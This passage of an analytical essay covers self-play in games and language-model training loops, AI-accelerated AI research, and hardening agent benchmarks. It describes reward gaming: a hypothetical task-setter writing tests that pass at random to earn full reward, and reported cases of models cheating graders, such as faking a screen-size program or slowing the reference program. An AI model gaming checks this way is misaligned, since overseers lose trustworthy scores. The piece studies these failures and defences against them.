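Self-play rarely produces large rings, which probably explains much of KataGo's trouble with them. Rarity cannot explain the losing first moves in Chomp, because every training game starts from the same position. Five-heap Nim is also small enough for self-play to revisit many positions, as the lookup table's success shows. The obstacle in Nim is that the function from positions to winning moves is hard to learn, since adding or removing a single counter can change the winning move completely.

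Errors in Nim are also much easier to measure, because anyone can check a move by calculating the nim-sum, whereas exposing KataGo's weakness took a specially trained adversary. However, the Nim programs were far smaller than KataGo and trained much less, so their failures are weaker evidence about what a large self-play run could achieve.

### Whether more computation helps

More search sometimes makes up for the network's errors. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take the whole heap of 10. This move got 0.29% of the visits in a search of 1,024 visits, but 99.1% in a search of about four million. Zhou and Riis also tested Leela Chess Zero on a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Its policy gave a losing pawn move a higher probability than the winning one, but the search found the winning move after a few visits.

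In other positions, even a huge search failed. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move cuts the 9 to 2, but the policy gave 97.4% of its probability to cutting it to 1. In about four million visits, the search tried the winning move roughly nine times. The full board has only 3,840 positions, so checking each one once would have found the answer with far less computation.

The seven-heap opening went wrong in a different way. The policy spread its probability almost evenly over the 49 legal moves, and the value output rated them all as about equal. After about four million visits, two winning moves, cutting the 11 to 4 and the 13 to 2, had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. An even split would have given them about 2% each. (The paper also lists cutting the 9 to 2 as a winning move, but the correct cut is to 6.)

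It is less clear whether more training would help. Zhou and Riis found that adding LSTM layers tended to make training unstable. However, they did not test a wide range of networks and settings, and they do not claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. In Connect Four, the plain self-play loop can do much better than it did here, since the best programs Neumann and Gros trained came within 10 Elo of a perfect solver.

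### Whether better inputs help

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, shows that Nim becomes much easier if the network also sees the previous position. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 3. The new nim-sum depends only on the heap that changed. It is the XOR of 5 (101) and 3 (011), which is 6 (110). The player can restore 0 by flipping the same bits in another heap, here by cutting the 4 (100) to 2 (010).

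Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters and a million training examples, each labelled with every winning move. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time. Guessing one of the 15 possible nim-sums would work about 7% of the time if all were equally common. The network that saw both positions eventually reached 99.998%.

The network got there after its accuracy plateaued at around 54%. At that stage, 46,204 of its 46,206 wrong moves differed from a correct change only in the lowest binary digit. A move with three digits right and one wrong still loses, so accuracy did not fully reflect the network's progress on the other digits until it learned the lowest one.

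The shortcut works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of 0. Otherwise, copying the opponent's change restores the earlier, nonzero nim-sum. The previous position had a nim-sum of 0 in every training example, but a weak self-play program would often fail to create such a position. Extra positions did not help in Chomp either, where a move can remove a large area and comparing the board with the previous one reveals no simple rule.

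### Whether a different network helps

Riis also proves that networks cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size if their number of layers is fixed and their weights and thresholds stay within a fixed range as the board grows. A few active inputs are always enough to switch on a unit in such a network, so the units can detect small patterns but cannot count across a large board.

The proof uses a position with one heap of 2 and many heaps of 0 or 1. The only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 2 if the number of heaps of 1 is even, and one counter if it is odd. Choosing the move therefore requires computing the parity of that number, which networks of this kind cannot do for arbitrarily large inputs.

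The theorem does not explain why the networks in the experiments failed, because they do not meet its conditions. An LSTM could in principle represent the winning rule by updating a running nim-sum after each heap, so its failure suggests that the main difficulty was finding the rule through training.

Another design plays out the rest of the game under four policies. Under the first, both players always take one counter, so the first player wins exactly when the total number of counters is odd. This result gives the lowest digit of the nim-sum. Under the others, the players take 2, 4 or 8 counters at a time while they can, and the results give the remaining digits.

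Riis trained a network to imitate these policies, and it correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost, compared with 76.8% when it used only the first policy. Two of the learned policies gave the wrong result about a quarter of the time, so the perfect score may not hold more widely. Riis designed the policies using the known solution to Nim and leaves open whether self-play could discover them.

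## Self-play in language models

In Go and Nim, people supply the game, and the program only has to learn it. Mathematics and programming have no opponent to beat, so researchers who want a language model to train itself have it write its own exercises. One copy of the model, the task-setter, writes problems for another copy, the solver, to attempt. Both learn by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

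The loop also needs a way to mark the solver's answers. Some loops run code and check the result, some treat the solver's most common answer as correct, and some use a language model as a judge. The task-setter's reward usually depends on how often the solver succeeds, which favours problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Papers often describe these loops as using "zero data", meaning that no exercises are supplied. Nearly all the loops still start from a model already trained on a huge amount of human text, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights.

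### Exercises that Python can mark

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model in both roles. Each exercise involves a short program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from a description and several examples. The researchers supplied one program, which returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote the rest. Each step of the loop has four parts:

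1. The model reads a few of its earlier exercises and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses restricted packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The solver makes several attempts, which Python marks.
4. Training updates the model on its results in both roles.

If s is the share of correct attempts, the task-setter's reward for a valid exercise is

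reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

With eight attempts, an exercise that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125.

Over the full training run, the average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for a Qwen2.5 coding model with 3 billion weights, from 40.2 to 50.4 for one with 7 billion, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion model beat the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on human-written problems, by 1.8 points. On exercises like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 steps.

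The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in mathematics but only 5.0 in coding, although all its exercises were about code. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained just 3.2 points overall. Self-play may therefore draw out skills that some models already had, as well as teach new ones.

### Exercises marked by majority vote

Python cannot directly mark most questions in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver's answers vote instead. R-Zero trains two separate copies of a model in turn. While the task-setter trains, the solver stays fixed and answers each question ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and p is the share of answers that match it:

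reward = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − q)

Here q is the share of the batch in the same group of similarly worded questions. Before this penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree, and 0 if all ten agree.

The task-setter then writes 8,000 questions, and R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match. The solver trains on them for 15 steps, earning 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training compares the answers to each question with one another:

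advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If all the answers match the label, or none do, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from that question.

Questions with p near one half are the most useful for training if the label is right, but a divided vote is also a sign that the label may be wrong. If six answers are 12 and four are 15, training makes 12 more likely even if the correct answer is 15.

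Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, and Google's Gemini served as the answer key for the labels:

| Round | Score with two models | Correct labels | Score with one shared model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
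| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. Training the task-setter helped, since a solver that learned from an untrained task-setter reached only 44.4. A larger Qwen3 model rose from 49.2 to 54.7 in three rounds, and two Llama-based models gained 2.1 and 2.7 points.

Other teams saw the same early peak. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports an R-Zero run on the same 4-billion-parameter model, using a different average score. That score rose from 56.8 to 65.6 in the first round, then stayed at 66.2 and 65.8. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that attacked KataGo, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and declined from round 9.

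Wrong labels cannot fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion model kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's existing biases. They attribute the shared model's faster decline to overconfidence, since the same network writes and answers the questions.

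Models can also plateau without a task-setter to invent new problems. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained two mathematics models on labels that the models produced themselves in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. The smaller model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse.

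### Different questions, same exercise

R-Zero penalises similarly worded questions within a batch, but the task-setter can still repeat an old question in the next round or reuse one calculation in differently worded questions. For example, a puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits needs the same equations as one about cars and their wheels.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's questions became more repetitive during training, even though a falling penalty for similar wording suggested they were becoming more varied. The share of new questions that GPT-4o classified as repeats, after comparing each with its three closest predecessors, rose from 71% to 84%. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell to 42.9 by round 5, almost back to where it started.

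R-Diverse adds two fixes to R-Zero. The first stores questions from all earlier rounds, penalises new questions that resemble them, and mixes old ones into the solver's training so that the solver doesn't forget them. The second compares questions by method instead of wording. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second network turns the program into a list of numbers for comparison.

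| | Start | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion model | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| 8-billion model | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse improved in every round through the fifth, the last that Li and colleagues ran. Its share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5 without the comparison by method.

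The fixes postpone the decline, but the gains still shrink. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.1 points in the first three rounds and 1.9 in the next two, and more than half the new questions were still repeats. The solver trained for only 75 steps over those five rounds, so a 15-round run would better test whether the improvement lasts.

### Exercises that need a judge

Essays and open-ended advice have no answer that can be checked with Python or by a vote. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the loop to these tasks by training a judge alongside the task-setter and the solver. The judge starts with some outside guidance from predefined pairs of better and worse answers.

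A solver can exploit a weak judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. Without a marking guide, the models chose the better answer 36% to 54% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. With an explicit guide, they chose it 64% to 84% of the time. The comparisons were selected because they are misleading, so judges should do better on ordinary ones. However, a solver in training will drift towards answers that mislead its judge.

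### Real code and search tools

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta on real software projects, which give the task-setter much richer material. As task-setter, the model explores a project, removes or changes code so that some tests fail, and then weakens the tests to hide the bug. As solver, it receives the broken project and the missing tests, and has to make all the tests pass.

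Automatic checks reject a bug unless tests that used to pass now fail and every changed file contributes to the failure. The loop also restores the original test files before grading a repair, so the solver cannot pass by editing them. It reuses failed repairs as new bugs, which look more like the mistakes programmers make.

Over 150 training steps, the model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It scored higher throughout training than a model trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. A solver trained only on a fixed set of bugs from earlier runs did worse, so the changing supply of bugs helped.

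This is the best evidence here against the view that such loops must stall early, although the run was too short to show where this one would stall. The projects did not guarantee good exercises. When the researchers asked for bugs without detailed guidance, the model made trivial one-line changes. In the best version of the instructions, they told it to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past improvements.

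Yu and colleagues also found that outside material makes questions more varied. They asked models for 1,000 questions per condition and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. Drawing on a whole collection of human-written examples raised the estimate to 29.1. They did not test whether training on the more varied questions would delay a plateau.

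Access to outside information doesn't always prevent a plateau. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a loop for models that use a search engine. Models trained this way matched or beat strong models trained on human-made questions. But *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists Dr. Zero and R-Zero among the loops that peak early and then decline.

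### How a task-setter could earn full reward and teach nothing

Wei and colleagues warn against running even their own loop for too long. If s is the share of eight repair attempts that succeed, the task-setter's reward for a valid bug is

reward = 1 − 1.8s if 0 < s < 1, and −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

The formula seems to favour bugs that the solver almost never fixes. But with only eight attempts, such a bug usually goes unfixed and earns −0.8. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward is

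1 − 1.8 × [p + (1 − p)⁸]

where (1 − p)⁸ is the chance that all eight attempts fail.

| Chance of fixing the bug, p | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | almost 0 | −0.62 |

The reward is highest when (1 − p)⁷ = 1/8, which gives a solver success rate p of about 0.26 (Wei and colleagues put it at around 0.2). Absolute Zero's formula peaks at the same rate when the solver makes eight attempts. A task-setter that can hold the success rate at this level gets the maximum reward even if the solver learns nothing.

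The simplest way is to write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. If the checks require repeatable results, the test can calculate a random-looking number from the solver's code and pass only if the number falls in the lowest 26% of its range. The same code then always gets the same result, but different repairs still succeed or fail by luck. The test can also make an exception for the original code, so the bug looks valid.

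Even if the tests are off limits, the task-setter can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver cannot find it. The solver could spoil this strategy by deliberately doing worse, but it has no incentive to.

A task-setter with less freedom can keep adjusting the difficulty of a single kind of problem. Suppose the solver gets each problem right 80% of the time, and the task-setter chains problems together so that the solver must get all of them right. With six problems, the success rate is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If the solver improves to 90% on each problem, a chain of 13 brings the rate back down to 25%. The solver gets a little better at one skill and gets no practice at the others.

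No one has reported a task-setter using the random-test strategy, and current ones may lack the situational awareness to find it. The incentive was also weak in practice. When Wei and colleagues removed the solve rate from the task-setter's reward and rewarded it only for valid bugs, the model did almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the task-setter too little information about what makes a bug useful.

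They advise basing the exercises on large and varied real-world material, keeping the task-setter close to its original instructions, and stopping before it sets only a narrow range of exercises.

### Whether each round brings something to learn

Liu and colleagues propose a general condition for lasting improvement: the amount of learnable information in the self-made data must rise from each round to the next. To define it, they look for the model P that gives the shortest total description of the data X, among models that fit within the learner's size and computing budget:

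total length = |P| + average of log(1 / P(X))

The first term, the length of the model, measures the patterns that the learner can extract. The second measures what the model still can't predict. A million zeros score low on both terms, while random digits score low on the first and high on the second. Useful exercises need a long model because they contain many patterns the learner can pick up. A larger learner may find patterns in data that look random to a smaller one, so the budget may have to grow with the learner.

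In a small test with an Absolute Zero-style loop, the learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the problems became less varied. This is consistent with the condition that learnable information must rise for improvement to continue, but does not prove it, since the experiments include no loop that meets the condition and keeps improving. The condition may also be stricter than necessary, because a solver could presumably keep improving if each round provided the same amount of structure it had not yet learned.

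Wang, Li and colleagues use a similar name for a simpler measure. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then check how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. In their 15-round R-Zero run, this difference reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six before the decline set in. They suggest stopping once the difference stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. It is a useful warning sign, but noise can also be hard to predict, so questions full of random characters would score highly.

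Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, where the loop starts from random weights. One network writes tiny programs, a computer runs them to produce strings of bytes, and a second network learns to predict each next byte. The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by inserting random bytes.

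They instead reward a program if training on its output would change the learner along the same line as its recent progress:

reward = |g · Δ|

Here g is the direction in which the output would push the learner's weights, and Δ is the rescaled change in the weights since the halfway point of training so far. Output that the learner has mastered barely pushes the weights, and noise pushes them in directions unrelated to earlier progress, so both should receive little reward.

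The learner then predicted text, images, speech and melodies that it had never trained on. Its error fell towards a floor as a power law in the computation used, at rates comparable to those from training on natural data. It improved much more slowly when trained on programs chosen at random from the same language, so the task-setter's choices helped it learn.

The researchers used natural text and DNA to choose some training settings, but never to train the networks. The result is about general patterns such as copying and nesting. A network trained only on the output of its own programs cannot learn facts about the world.

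### How these loops differ from Go

| | Go | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the rules | People, in advance | Python, but the task-setter writes the programs | The task-setter, within a general instruction | Real projects, but the task-setter chooses the bugs and tests |
| How reliable the score is | Exact | Exact for valid programs | 71% of labels correct in round 1, 42% in round 4 | Exact for the chosen tests |
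| What earns the opponent a high reward | Winning | Exercises the solver rarely gets right | Questions that divide the solver's answers | Bugs the solver rarely fixes |

The last row may matter most. A Go program wins by exposing its opponent's weaknesses, but a task-setter gets no more reward for exposing a new weakness than for returning to an old one, as long as the success rate is on target. Wei and colleagues therefore expect extensive self-play to explore the possibilities of Go or chess much more thoroughly than those of a task-setting game.

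Playing an opponent doesn't force progress everywhere in Go either, since KataGo played millions of games without learning to judge ring-shaped groups of stones. But its overall rating kept rising despite this weakness, whereas R-Zero lost almost all its gains. Exact scores probably explain part of the difference, because a Go program never trains on the wrong winner, even when its games are repetitive. However, exact scores are not enough on their own. In the loop that Liu and colleagues tested, Python marked every answer and the solver still got worse.

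## What the games say about AI that improves AI

AI companies now use AI models to help build the next models, which can resemble self-play on a larger scale. Self-play changes a network's weights, while people design the search, the loss and the training schedule. An AI system that does research can change those too. If the comparison holds despite this difference, we should expect fast early gains, a long flattening and weaknesses that don't show up in the scores.

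### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero's release in October 2017 revived an old debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve itself might quickly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson expected slower progress, with many companies building specialised parts and selling them to one another.

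Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. Its design was simple, and a single company built it without relying on a market for specialised components. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them. No AI had redesigned itself during that time, so he concluded that capabilities can rise quickly even without self-improvement.

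He expected the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can make its own data, and he answered that humans still took centuries to learn the game. He said that anyone who believed the need for real-world knowledge would hold AI back should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Nobody disputed fast progress on narrow tasks. He argued that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat humans at something, such as sorting and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most real problems still required complicated combinations of tools, so he thought the best evidence would be how complex the most broadly capable systems turned out to be.

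Language models have since weakened that reply, because a single network trained by fairly simple methods can now write code, prove theorems and draft essays. Hanson was still right that AlphaGo Zero couldn't settle the debate. It learned quickly by applying one good method, while the debate was about how fast the methods themselves could improve.

KataGo is a better test of that, and it partly supports both sides. In an earlier exchange about Go on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and that most innovation comes from detailed practice. KataGo's methods fit this well, since each of the six that Wu measured cut the computation by a factor of only 1.25 to 1.65. But Wu was the sole author of the paper, and his program overtook one that Facebook had trained with about 50 times the computation, which fits Yudkowsky's view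 that a small team can pull far ahead.

### When research speeds itself up

Economists would treat this as a question about returns to research effort. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much capability a given amount of computation buys. Let L be research labour, whether human or AI, and C the computation available for experiments. A simple model is

growth rate of A = k × L^0.55 × C^0.45 / A^β

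where k is a constant. The exponents on labour and computation come from a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses to study Anthropic. The last term is a standard way to represent ideas getting harder to find. With the same labour and computation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

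Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the supply of computation stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research work, so L doubles. That speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Whether this outweighs the growing difficulty depends on β:

| β | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
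|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.84 | 5.2 years |
| 0.55 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 25 years |

Progress accelerates if β is below the threshold of 0.55 and slows down if β is above it. If companies could expand their experiments as fast as their AI labour, the two exponents would add up to 1, and the threshold would also be 1. If people still have to do an essential part of the work, the threshold is lower and acceleration is harder to sustain.

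In the model, a faster pace is also hard to sustain. Before AI helped with research, hiring and new chips had to raise research input just fast enough to offset new ideas getting harder to find. At twice the pace, the easy ideas run out twice as fast, so research input has to grow twice as fast too.

### What the game record can tell apart

Efficiency in this model never hits a ceiling. Even with β at 0.80, it keeps doubling, only at longer and longer intervals. For progress to stop at some level, the gains have to shrink much faster. Suppose research comes in rounds, and each round multiplies efficiency by some factor:

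| Rounds completed | Factors 2, 2, 2, 2, … | Factors 2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25, … | Factors 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 4.76 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 101 | 4.77 |

The gains shrink in the last two columns, but total growth has a ceiling only in the last. In the middle column the gains are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and so on, and their sum grows without limit. In the last column each gain is half the one before, so the sum never passes 200%, and the compounded total never passes about 4.8 times the starting value.

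KataGo's two savings are too few to tell these patterns apart, because the last two columns are identical for the first two rounds. The savings also didn't come from comparable rounds of research, since the first combined many methods and the second came from a few months of refinement.

The steady gain in Elo per doubling of computation also doesn't show whether better methods are about to run out. It measures how much strength extra computation adds while the method stays the same, so it could be the same in either case.

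The results from games count against the idea that a self-play program learns faster simply because it has become stronger. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, stronger programs gained no more Elo from a doubling of compute than weaker ones did. The large jumps in efficiency came from people, and language models trained on exercises they generate themselves have often stopped improving within a few rounds. If AI research works the same way, AI systems would help with it but would not make progress accelerate for long.

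The opposing argument is that these loops stalled or slowed because nobody let them change their own design. KataGo's 2020 stall ended when its developers lowered the learning rate, a change the program could not make itself. An AI agent that could read the training logs might have suggested lowering the rate weeks earlier. No AI system in 2019 could have invented KataGo's training methods, so the fact that people did is weak evidence about what current systems can invent.

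I find the second argument more convincing as an objection to the analogy than as a forecast.

New ideas still need testing, and tests take computation. Wu needed separate training runs to measure his six methods, and an AI that proposed a hundred times as many changes would have needed far more computation to try them all. Better judgement about which changes to try would reduce the computation needed but not eliminate it.

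### Measurements from AI companies

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models.

According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores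 were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

"Twice as fast" means that the models gain in one year what used to take two, not that they become twice as good in the same time. Fogelson and colleagues describe a similar index that rises roughly with the logarithm of training computation, as Elo does in the board games.

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic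 in October 2026*, 2026).

A new method can also speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged. A one-time saving in Go produces the same pattern. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's internal models rule out a single jump because they continue the faster trend.

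If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on training computation as well as on better software. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. This is the range you get if software supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
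2. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the supply of computation hasn't changed, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in progress, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further, to perhaps 10 times.

A tenfold increase means each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and people can easily misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

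Tadepalli questions the second step. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments too. Under the equation above, a 2.5-fold increase in software progress requires 5.3 times as much labour if computation is unchanged. If computation for experiments also rose 2.5-fold, 2.5 times as much labour would be enough, and labour alone would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.7. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra computation is counted. METR's finding about training computation doesn't resolve this objection, because the computation used to train the final models is separate from the computation used for experiments.

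The difference matters for future progress because AI labour can grow as the models improve, while more experiments require more chips, which take time to build. Cotra expects the speed-up could compound very quickly, and according to the subtitle of her article, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One year at double speed is also compatible with either side of the threshold, because AI's contribution grew from a low level in that time, and such a rise can exceed the growth in difficulty for a while even if β is high.

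By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Google and Anthropic may really differ, or their assessments may measure different things. Automating one part of research does little to speed up the whole if another part, such as waiting for experiments, takes most of the time.

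### Whether hidden weaknesses would survive

Self-play corrected mistakes that made KataGo lose games against itself, but mistakes about large rings of stones rarely did. A research loop has the same limitation, since it corrects only the flaws its tests reveal. A model could keep improving on benchmarks while a weakness that no benchmark covers persists or gets worse.

Research faces checks that self-play lacks. Users run into failures, other laboratories try to repeat results, and a method that works in a small experiment also has to work at full scale. Outside reviewers can also disagree with a company's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

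These checks are useful, but ordinary use can miss a lot. Professionals studied with KataGo for years before a specially trained adversary exposed the ring weakness. Developers who want to find such failures in AI research probably have to attack their own tests.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tried this on benchmarks for AI agents. Each task comes with a grader, a program that checks the result. The researchers asked three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks without solving them, and the models found a way to cheat on 323, or 16%. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. A model instead replaced the program that reports the screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answer.

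Companies also use tasks like these to train models, so a faulty grader can reward cheating as well as inflate a score.

To repair the graders, Zhong and colleagues set up a loop with three roles:

1. A hacker tries to pass the task without solving it.
2. A fixer changes the grader to block the trick.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver still passes.

The hacker could read the grader's code, and fixers shared their repairs across tasks. Both the hacker and the fixer were Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. The researchers then tested the repaired graders with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not see the code. KernelBench asks for fast programs for graphics processors, and Terminal Bench sets tasks on a computer's command line:

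| Benchmark | Attempt | Passed the original grader | Passed the repaired grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Cheating with published tricks | 62% | 0% |
| | Cheating without hints | 76% | 0% |
| | Honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench | Cheating with published tricks | 50% | 39% |
| | Cheating without hints | 39% | 17% |
| | Honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, the repairs at first produced a grader that rejected every honest attempt by the models. To save computation, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution that never used the standard method for submitting custom code, so the fixer blocked that method along with the cheats. The researchers then had the fixer loosen the grader, which brought the honest pass rate back to 98% without letting the test attacks through. A loop can thus make a test useless while making it harder to cheat,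 much as KataGo's passing patch stopped one attack but caused losses in seki.

Access to the grader's code made a large difference. KernelBench scores a program by how much faster it runs than a reference program. One hacker that could read the grader found a way to slow down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of the 49 attempts without hints or access found that trick.

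A weaker version of the loop, with no access to the code and no shared repairs, stopped after two rounds because its hacker could find no more successful attacks. The grader was secure by the loop's own measure, but Claude Opus 4.7 could still cheat it 61% of the time, as often as before the repairs. KataGo's defences had the same problem, since beating the latest known adversary was little indication that they would beat the next one.

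The 0% on KernelBench also calls for some caution. The researchers collected the test attacks once and ran the same ones against every version of the grader, so the stronger models could not adapt to the repairs. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. In a harder test, Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against each defended version of KataGo, and those adversaries kept winning.

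Still, software graders are easier to repair than KataGo's network. A fixer can often remove a whole class of cheats with one change, such as running the timer where the tested program can't alter it. Nobody knows how to fix the way a neural network evaluates rings as cleanly. The results on Terminal Bench are less encouraging because its tasks vary more, and a repair for one task often doesn't help with another.

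Some tasks have no adequate grader. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no change to the grader can detect whether an agent skipped the overwriting. The developers would have to rebuild the environment to make the difference visible.
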